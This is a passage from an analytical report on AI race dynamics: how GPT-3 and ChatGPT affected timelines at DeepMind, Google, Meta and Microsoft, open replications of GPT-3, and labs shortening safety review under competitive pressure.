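which reproduces his range. But two of the estimates use the same data, and Cottier concedes that the interval should probably be wider for that reason. If all three errors moved together, the margin would be 10 months and the range 1 to 21. The 10 months is also one standard deviation of his trend results (leaving out the 75), and in a normal distribution one standard deviation either way covers about 68% of cases, not 90%. With both corrections the margin is about 16 months, and the range then includes the possibility that GPT-3 wasn't early at all.

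### Whether GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google

A model can arrive earlier than expected without speeding up work at other labs. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up scaling work at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered it by intuition for two reasons. Interest in models like GPT-3 had been growing at the top labs since 2018, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either lab had been planning.

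If the six-month estimate is right, DeepMind would otherwise have finished training Gopher around June 2021. The low end of the interval gives January 2021, and the high end gives June 2022.

The best evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, to use in research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). DeepMind's project therefore began months before the GPT-3 paper, so the paper cannot have caused it, but Irving said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He didn't say whether that push brought more chips, more staff or a larger target, or how long the work would have taken without it.

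Cottier also left open what he meant by "GPT-3". He couldn't determine whether DeepMind was responding to the paper, the publicity in July or inside knowledge that reached it before either. This is a serious gap for a lab deciding how to release a model, because a less striking paper or a later API would have helped only if DeepMind was responding to publication. Neither would have stopped news from travelling between researchers who know each other.

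The safety-lab researcher's remark about a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher added that it was hard to know for sure and that other groups were already training larger models every few months. Cottier also used the remark twice, once in the 11-month figure and again to support the six-month figure, although he noted the overlap.

Cottier considers independent discovery of a similar model unlikely, although he thinks the four months between Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curves and GPT-3 gave another lab just enough time to prepare, train and publish one. He estimates that without the two papers, another developer would have needed about six more months (again with a range of 1 to 18). Part of his reasoning is that no comparable model appeared within six months of GPT-3. But DeepMind kept Gopher private for twice that long, so the lack of a published model is weak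 evidence that nobody else was developing one.

Later accounts mostly support Cottier's view that the top labs lacked conviction rather than means. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, assumes that DeepMind had the ability and the resources. It attributes OpenAI's move partly to the company having something to prove in 2019, when people commonly thought it lacked a clear focus. Mallaby's 2026 book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying in an interview for the book that he would have expected training on trillions of words to give a "pathetic" result. Hassabis was speaking years later and about language models in general, so the quotation doesn't establish that he changed his mind when GPT-3 appeared. It does suggest why a well-funded lab would wait for someone else to try.

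Turc believed that another lab would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but she wouldn't guess when and said it was unclear whether Google would have made it a priority. That fits Hao's view that full commitment to scaling came only with ChatGPT. GPT-3 probably led DeepMind and Google to develop their large models sooner, as both Irving's account and the safety-lab researcher's opinion suggest. Because DeepMind had already started, a speed-up of a few months is more plausible than one of a year or more, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than Cottier's wide interval.

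### Copies made because OpenAI kept the weights

Other developers built similar models because they objected to OpenAI's restrictions, and their link to GPT-3 is much better documented than DeepMind's. Meta's researchers wrote in their paper on OPT-175B that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to study how large language models work. BigScience, an international research collaboration, complained that only a few industrial labs could fully use such models, and it released BLOOM "to change this status quo".

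EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers that included Leahy, set out to replicate GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study it for safety. Its difficulties show how much the need for computing power protected OpenAI. Google gave the group free use of its chips but could not spare enough of them, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered its hardware. In return for testing the machines and working out what training a large model required, the volunteers could train their own model and give it away. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed CoreWeave's orders. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021. The following February it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion, though GPT-3 was still nearly nine times larger.

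Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way such efforts build on one another. One developer has a closed model that nobody else can yet make. Others then publish tools, data, smaller models and details of their methods, and each publication supplies something the next developer was missing. For example:

1. OpenAI published GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA based a larger model, Megatron, heavily on it.
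2. NVIDIA published its training code in September 2019. The code encourages people to train models on NVIDIA's chips, so the company had a commercial reason to share it.
3. EleutherAI used this code for GPT-NeoX-20B and took many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper.
4. EleutherAI also published its training text, a collection called the Pile.
5. Meta used NVIDIA's code and part of the Pile for OPT-175B.

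Together, these publications greatly reduced the work of rebuilding GPT-3, though none of them released the model itself. Rethink Priorities rates open-source tools as the most important driver of the cascade, followed by the details that accumulate across research papers. The ratings are Cottier's own judgement. He estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner.

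The cascade mainly helped developers who were behind. By the time Meta released OPT-175B, DeepMind had Gopher and a more efficient successor, Chinchilla, and Google had the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Cottier doubts that the open copies did much to speed up the top labs. They did let hundreds or thousands more people run a GPT-3-like model on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them for misuse or cut them off.

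BLOOM also brought public money into the field, as two French research agencies contributed €3 million for its training on a national supercomputer.

### China and South Korea

Developers in China and South Korea published large models in their own languages within about a year of GPT-3. Huawei's PanGu-alpha, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, had support from Peng Cheng Lab, which the Chinese government sponsors. Its developers apparently stopped training too early for it to reach its potential, and Cottier couldn't say whether they had run out of time or money or hit a technical fault. HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, was the first model after GPT-3 to be both public and GPT-3-like by Cottier's definition.

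GPT-3 attracted plenty of interest in China and South Korea. It made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country during 2020, and South Korea came second. Shevlane warns that Google's users in China are few and unlikely to be typical.

Cottier reasons that these projects probably started after GPT-3 became public, because a developer can build such a model in well under a year. This is plausible but relies on timing alone. Huawei and Naver also had access to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curves and to better chips, and both had their own reason to build a model, since only 7% of GPT-3's training data was in languages other than English. By August 2022, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu AI had announced GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. His evidence that GPT-3 prompted these projects is weaker than his evidence for DeepMind,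 which included a witness's account.

### OpenAI's months of delay

OpenAI had GPT-3 for some time before announcing it. "We delayed the paper," Cameron told Shevlane. Cameron described this as one of the things OpenAI could do about the risks of AGI, but said a delay of months "doesn't really count". Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that OpenAI could have published four months sooner.

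The main effect of the delay on OpenAI was anxiety. Cameron described being under pressure the whole time, because it would have been very damaging if another lab had published first. Shevlane's interviews give no estimate of that damage, and OpenAI avoided it because nobody else announced a comparable model for another year.

Each month that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper postponed the larger models that followed by up to a month, if rivals began to speed up only when they saw it. The effect was smaller if they had already heard about GPT-3 privately. Cottier believes that this delay and DeepMind's decision to keep Gopher quiet for a year both slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He also thinks OpenAI may have published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, and wants labs to examine more carefully whether they are in a race to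 publish.

Cameron expected the cost of computation to protect GPT-3 from imitators for "a year, at best". This was about right for well-funded companies, but everyone else took longer. Other developers had published open copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months, while an open equivalent of GPT-3 took nearly two years.

Some companies that caught up with OpenAI copied its restrictions as well as its model. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel both trained GPT-3-like models, sold access through an API and adopted usage rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's name, where it appeared in the company's own terms of use, often linked by mistake to OpenAI's charter.

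## ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could have competed with it, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which it had created in 2021. LaMDA made headlines in the summer of 2022 when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the network design behind both chatbots, in 2017.

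*Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) gives two reasons why Google held LaMDA back. Google feared that releasing a model that could produce inaccurate, biased or disturbing answers would be irresponsible and harm its reputation. A conversation also offered no obvious place for advertisements, and search earned Google more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

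Google therefore learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically feasible. In March 2023, Pichai told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023) that the technical progress hadn't surprised him, because Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's team was. He was more surprised by how users received the chatbot. He thought Google had perhaps looked harder at where such models go wrong, while users saw what they could do with them.

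Other Google managers gave similar accounts. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 9to5Google (2022) reported that staff at a company meeting were worried about falling behind even though Google had similar technology. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the conversational approach met "a need that people seem to have", and then discussed its problems. Jack Krawczyk, later a senior director on Google's own chatbot, told Kahn that Google had held off putting LaMDA into its voice assistant because the model was unreliable. The company had been waiting for a signal that users were ready.

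ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months even though it often made things up, which weakened the main argument for not releasing Google's LaMDA chatbot. Its popularity threatened Google more than it did other labs. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a search start-up, told New York Times reporters Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer to each query won't click on any ads.

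### Google's response by date

Google's public announcements are easy to date, but accounts of the decisions behind them come mostly from the New York Times and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeated those accounts, so a dozen articles about the code red may all be based on the same memo.

| Date | Days after ChatGPT | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Up to 31 | Google's founders met executives to discuss ChatGPT | Two unnamed people; Pichai later confirmed he had met them |
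| By 21 December 2022 | 21 | Managers declared a code red and reassigned teams | Press report drawing on a memo and an audio recording |
| By 20 January 2023 | 51 | Google planned more than 20 new products | Slide presentation and two unnamed people |
| 6 February 2023 | 68 | Google announced its chatbot, Bard | Public |
| Early March 2023 | About 100 | Google told its largest services to add generative AI | Unnamed people; Google played it down |
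| 21 March 2023 | 111 | Google opened Bard to the public | Public |
| 20 April 2023 | 141 | Google merged its two main AI labs | Public |
| 10 May 2023 | 161 | Google showed AI features for Gmail, Maps, Photos and search | Public |

Grant and Metz first reported the code red on 21 December. They cite the memo and the recording as evidence that Pichai had held a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. They don't state whether the words "code red" appear in either. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse and harmful content) and other departments to developing and releasing AI products until a conference in May. Some of them worked on image generators to compete with OpenAI's DALL-E. Li adds in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that Google planned to offer LaMDA to other companies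 through its cloud business and considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users.

Pichai disputes part of this, telling Hard Fork, "I did not issue a code red". He said he was asking teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) accordingly attributes the order to someone in management, whereas the newspaper had named Pichai in January. It remains unclear who used the words first, but that matters less for the race effect than Pichai's confirmation that he wanted staff to move faster.

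The January report, which Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) quotes at length, also described the return of founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019. Pichai invited them back, and in several meetings they reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. Pichai later confirmed that he had called them and that Brin had been spending time with engineers. The claim that Brin was writing code himself comes only from a press report. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told Kahn that the founders came back because they were excited about the technology.

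According to Bloomberg, the code red also required every Google service with more than a billion users to adopt generative AI within months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* summarises that report, in which one employee complained that Google was "throwing spaghetti at the wall". A Google spokesperson replied that the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally, and that most employees weren't spending extra time on AI. The order has never been published, but the features Google showed in May fit Bloomberg's description well, since they covered several of the company's largest services.

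### Bard's launch and the merger

Google built Bard quickly, using research it had been doing for years. The chatbot ran on a small version of LaMDA, and Google announced it just before Microsoft presented a new version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. In a screenshot in Google's announcement, Bard's answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth had taken those in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the mistake.

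Language models make such errors even when their developers aren't rushed. But this one appeared in promotional material that Google's staff could have checked with a quick search, so it suggests a rushed announcement more than a flaw specific to Bard.

The way Google trained Bard is better evidence of haste. Google paid contractors to rate the chatbot's answers because it had far fewer conversations with real users than OpenAI had. One rater told the Washington Post that raters got as little as five minutes to assess detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. Some contractors later complained to the US labour regulator that their employer, Appen, had dismissed them for speaking out about pay and deadlines. Google called this a matter between Appen and its employees and said the ratings were only one of many inputs.

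Bard's reception was lukewarm. A little over a week after the public launch, Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He said the company had chosen to start with a small model until it knew it could handle a larger one, and promised to move Bard to a more capable model very soon.

In April Google combined Google Brain, its research group in California, with DeepMind in London. Kahn calls this the most visible change Pichai had made to Google's structure during the upheaval. In his announcement, quoted in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Pichai said that progress was faster than ever and that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". A former Google AI researcher said the company's wider attitude had shifted from "peacetime" to "wartime".

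The timing suggests that ChatGPT hastened the merger, but Google already had a reason to combine the two labs. Each had trained its own giant language model, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM, and pooling staff and chips would have saved money. ChatGPT probably made this duplication harder to defend, though Pichai's statements at the time don't establish when the labs would otherwise have merged.

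### What Google might have done anyway

Google built LaMDA and PaLM before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can only have influenced when Google released its products, who worked on them and how strictly the company reviewed them.

In a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that it still had a lot of issues and that people would not have accepted it from Google. Bard opened to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT. If "a few months" means four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released Bard almost exactly when it would have anyway, but if it means ten, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by about six months.

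The remark is convenient for Pichai, because it implies that OpenAI only narrowly beat him. He was less certain in March 2023, when Hard Fork asked how much safety and product considerations had each delayed Bard and he said it was "tough to say". Krawczyk's account suggests that OpenAI had a larger effect on Google's timing, since a company waiting for a signal from users might have waited much longer if OpenAI hadn't supplied one.

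Google's staffing changes are firmer evidence because they came within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and the memo and recording link them to it. Engineers also gained easier access to Google's models. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers often tested ideas on other companies' models because they couldn't easily use Google's best ones. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

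By February, Google was also responding to Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI the month before, according to Fortune (2023). It is hard to tell how much of Bard's rushed announcement was a response to ChatGPT and how much to the approaching Bing launch.

Google reorganised in response to what it thought users might do next, but the damage it feared was slow to appear. By July 2023 its share of the search market had risen slightly since the launch of the new Bing, to 93.1%, while Bing's share had stayed at 2.8%. ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits in June, against 88 billion a month for Google's search engine. It was too early to judge from market share whether Google's fear was justified, but in a survey of 650 Americans that May, 60% of those aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT questions to using Google.

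### Faster review at Google

The slide presentation described in January set out a process called the "green lane", which would push staff who checked for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Product teams would also find ways to conduct some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Pichai told Hard Fork that the aim was to remove bottlenecks in a large company and that Google's commitment to safety was unwavering. He added that Google could have released some products earlier but had chosen to take its time.

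Bloomberg gathered the most detailed evidence against that account. Its report, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products said they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Employees also said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products the company called "experiments".

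In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her reviewers that they might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories before launch. Gennai said products still needed 100% for child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. The team might once have insisted on 99%. Bloomberg doesn't report the score Bard received.

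Employees who tested Bard before its public launch found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, two of Google's reviewers tried to stop the launch, according to the New York Times report excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*.

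Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. That group then approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, reviewers objected and Google went ahead. A company may reasonably overrule its reviewers, so the case that review got weaker also depends on the green lane and Gennai's lower fairness score.

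Gennai was also recorded describing a meeting at which Walker said that releasing AI products was the company's priority and told executives to fast-track them. Communications Today, which republished the New York Times report, adds that according to Gennai, some executives said they would maintain safety standards. Gennai's team had already documented several dangers of chatbots, including false information, users' emotional attachment and mass harassment online.

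ChatGPT can't account for all of the weakness in Google's review. More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources dated a turning point to the removal of the ethical AI team's leaders, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Two employees said ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. In January 2023 the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, but these were part of about 12,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft staff raised concerns about the technology behind a planned chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT appeared and ten months before the dispute over Bard.

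Other staff told Bloomberg that Google had tested Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Pichai was also open about Bard's faults, saying on television in April that no one in the field had solved the problem of models making things up (Fordyce and Murray, 2023, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*). By then, Google had given Bard a button that let users check its answers with an ordinary search.

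Google probably accepted more risk because of ChatGPT. The green lane, Gennai's instructions and the decision to launch over reviewers' objections are consistent with one another, and all came within four months of ChatGPT's release. It is less clear how far this applies to catastrophic risks. A company that lowers its standard for biased or mistaken answers might still refuse to launch a model that could help someone build a weapon. Google also kept its 100% threshold for child safety.

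### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI faced similar complaints in April 2025. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days instead of months to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it was confident in its methods.

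The length of testing is an imperfect measure of its quality. An automated test might cover in a day what once took people weeks, but it will find only the kinds of danger its designers thought to test for. The report was also about competition in general, so it can't show that any one rival's release led OpenAI to shorten its tests.

That same month OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks from its models. In it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

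These conditions make the clause more limited than a general right to match competitors, but it still allows one company's careless release to justify lower standards at another. The race models describe a similar effect, in which a close competitor leads the front-runner to take less care over safety. OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions had been met. The clause is evidence that OpenAI planned for such a situation, but it doesn't show that the company ever lowered a safeguard because of it.

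### Meta, Amazon and Baidu

Meta also reacted to ChatGPT. Its employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to one of six current and former Google and Meta employees interviewed in January 2023 for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The memos don't show what Meta's managers decided about review. At the end of February, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new product group that combined the company's generative AI teams.

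Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, confirmed its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, the day after Google announced Bard. At the chatbot's presentation in March 2023, which used recorded demonstrations, chief executive Robin Li admitted that the product was not perfect and said Baidu was unveiling it because of market demand. Like Google, Baidu already had the underlying technology, having developed Ernie models since 2019, and Li's explanation suggests that demand determined the launch date.

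Amazon, whose main AI customers were businesses, had less to lose from a free chatbot. In April 2023 it announced Bedrock, a cloud service offering models from several companies alongside its own. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that month that Amazon had been working on large language models for a while, so its plans may have been less influenced by ChatGPT than Google's were. But Amazon is a poor baseline for measuring how much ChatGPT sped Google up, because Amazon's customers had also seen ChatGPT and were asking cloud companies for something similar.

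### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was the company under pressure. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo that called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Altman didn't specify which fixes should come first.

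OpenAI still reported 800 million weekly users. Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, a looser measure because it also counts people who use it only once a month. But OpenAI was spending heavily and hoped to raise another $100 billion, so a loss of momentum could have damaged its finances before many users left. Altman had warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds" the week before.

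OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Work on the reasoning model promised in the memo was already under way, so the code red could have affected only its final preparation and launch date. The delayed projects are better evidence that OpenAI changed its plans, because Altman set aside work the company had intended to do, including a possible new source of revenue.

Because of those delays, a code red may not speed up the race overall. Moving engineers from agents to a chatbot speeds up work on the chatbot but slows work on agents, so the net effect depends on how much each matters to the race. Autonomous agents can act without a person approving each step, so delaying them might even reduce some risks for a while. Goldman's account of the memo mentions no cut in safety testing.

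Google's code red was broader than OpenAI's. Google moved staff from across the company onto a type of product it had been reluctant to release, while OpenAI concentrated staff on a product it had sold for years. Google's plans, reported soon after its code red, also included faster review.

### How much a code red can prove

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used code reds before, whenever it wanted to focus on one particular topic. Code red is the highest of its three alert levels, according to Oreskovic (2025), in *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google*. Since code reds are a regular management tool at OpenAI, outsiders can't treat each one as proof of an unusual threat, despite the dramatic name.

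A written code red that names a competitor is still good evidence that managers saw that competitor as a threat and wanted staff to change their work, but it is weak evidence of how much faster staff worked. The journalist Casey Newton understood that many people's bonuses and promotions at Google now depended on AI goals, which would have given them a strong reason to act. Google's claim that most employees spent no extra time on AI suggests a smaller effect. To measure the effect, a researcher would need the project schedules from before the order, the staff assigned to each project, and the tests planned for each launch. Neither company has published these.

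A company can also respond to rivals without declaring a code red. In May 2026 Pichai admitted in Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model works on a software project over many steps. He said that the leading labs had all seen an inflection point in coding and were responding to it. He also said that the amount of text Google's staff processed with its AI coding tools was doubling every week, and that the data was helping Google improve its models. Pichai described no emergency order and said that a company of Google's size could pursue several priorities at once.

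## Microsoft's investment and venture funding

Court records from two lawsuits show that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on Microsoft's $10 billion investment well before ChatGPT launched. The deal looks like a reaction to the chatbot because Microsoft invested in January 2023, less than two months after the launch.

The first lawsuit, *United States v. Google*, made public a 2019 email about Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google. In the second, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused the organisation and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. The Seattle news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from that case and notes that they are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).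 The verdict therefore doesn't settle why Microsoft invested.

### How Google's BERT moved Microsoft

Before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it turned down the company's 2017 request for 10,000 servers to train software that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, worked out the cost and refused to "take a complete bath" for the sake of publicity, so OpenAI took the project to Google. Early in 2018 Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, recalled that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough.

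Eighteen months later Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates to say he had been wrong to dismiss the leading labs' competition over "game-playing" stunts. The labs had reused the computing systems they built for games to train language models, he explained, and Microsoft could not easily do the same. A heavily redacted copy of the email, dated 12 June 2019, survives as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

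Scott's example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in October 2018. Microsoft had the design, but it needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had finished the model at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had gained a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models. Scott noted that one measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had already jumped by 10 percentage points, and that Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

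Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain "why I want us to do this". A rival's published model had therefore helped bring about an investment, an unusually well-documented race effect. But BERT alarmed Scott mainly because it was hard to copy. If Microsoft's engineers had rebuilt it in a fortnight, its publication might have reassured him.

In the email, Scott was more likely giving reasons for a deal already in progress than proposing one. An internal OpenAI memo from the same month set out the approval rights Microsoft would get, and the companies announced the deal in July. Confino (2024) probably gives the email too much credit by describing it as what eventually started Microsoft's AI investment.

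The documents also complicate Hao's story of the private demonstration to Gates in April 2019. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott made the decision because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. The demonstration may have softened Gates's opposition without making him an advocate.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest another $1 billion. Microsoft also had an effective veto over major decisions, because it had contributed 85% of the money that counted in votes on them. Hood expected the real profit to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

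### Deals and demonstrations in order

| Date | Microsoft's step | What OpenAI or Google had shown |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Announced a $1 billion investment | BERT and GPT-2 in public, a larger GPT-2 to Gates |
| September 2020 | Took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | The GPT-3 paper in May, popular demonstrations in July |
| March 2021 | Agreed to invest up to $2 billion more | GPT-3 on sale through OpenAI's API |
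| April 2022 | Was preparing to invest another $10 billion | No public chatbot from OpenAI |
| Summer 2022 | Began negotiating the $10 billion | New progress, shown privately to Gates |
| 20 October 2022 | Was in "advanced talks", according to the press | Still no public chatbot |
| January 2023 | Invested $10 billion | ChatGPT, on 30 November |

Microsoft's GPT-3 licence is the step that most closely followed a landmark release. It gave Microsoft access to the model's code, while OpenAI's other customers could use GPT-3 only through the API, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly in talks for further funding*. Nadella later told *WIRED*, in an interview that OnMSFT quotes, that he "became a believer" with GPT-3. He was struck that the model had become good at writing code though it had not been trained only on code.

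That is good evidence that GPT-3 impressed Nadella, but weaker evidence that its publication did. A release matters most to people who have no other way to learn about the model, and Nadella could probably have seen GPT-3 without a published paper or an API, because Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and supplied its computers.

Microsoft didn't disclose its 2021 investment in OpenAI until January 2023, so nobody outside the two companies could react to it before then. During the negotiations, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Research papers also influenced Microsoft's spending in this period. A 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard argued that models needed far more parameters than people had thought. It helped persuade Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure, according to GeekWire's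 history of the company's AI work.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the $10 billion deal

Nadella wrote in an April 2022 email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM built the personal computer but bought its operating system from Microsoft, which then earned most of the profit. GeekWire reported that the email came out at the trial, where Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams went without the chips that OpenAI used.

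The press learned of the talks on 20 October 2022, 41 days before ChatGPT's launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). The original report, The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft*, gave two commercial reasons for a deal: it could increase use of Azure, and it would keep OpenAI's business away from Amazon and Google.

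ChatGPT didn't speed up Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Documents for prospective investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal, according to a Semafor report cited in The Financial Gazette's *Microsoft is reportedly in talks to pump another $10 billion*. Microsoft announced the investment in the second half of January, so the deal closed slightly late. The $10 billion figure also predates ChatGPT. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that revenue to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion.

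Private demonstrations are a more likely cause. Gates has recalled that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI showed him progress that surprised him, including answers to questions from an advanced school biology exam. He probably saw an early version of GPT-4, which outside testers received soon afterwards. Nadella often asks for Gates's opinion on technology. But the April email shows Microsoft was preparing the investment before that summer, so the demonstration can at most have made an existing plan more attractive.

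The revenue target is the best argument on the other side. OpenAI earned only about $35 million in 2022, according to unnamed sources in Fortune (2023), roughly a third of what Altman had said Microsoft required, but Microsoft still invested. Perhaps ChatGPT's millions of users or GPT-4 made up for the missing revenue. Altman may also have presented Microsoft's hope as a requirement to motivate his staff. If the target was real, ChatGPT might have rescued a deal in trouble, though none of the disclosed documents describes it that way.

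Microsoft would probably have made a large investment around the same time without ChatGPT. The chatbot more clearly affected what Microsoft asked for next. In mid-January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging, adding that "sooner is best". Two weeks later, Altman reported that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI launched a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February.

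A memo to Microsoft's board that January projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion. According to a footnote, the projected return would rise 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the sum as a target in planning documents. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

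### The terms since April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have since given each other more freedom, first in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) published the main points of the April agreement, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) supplied some of the figures.

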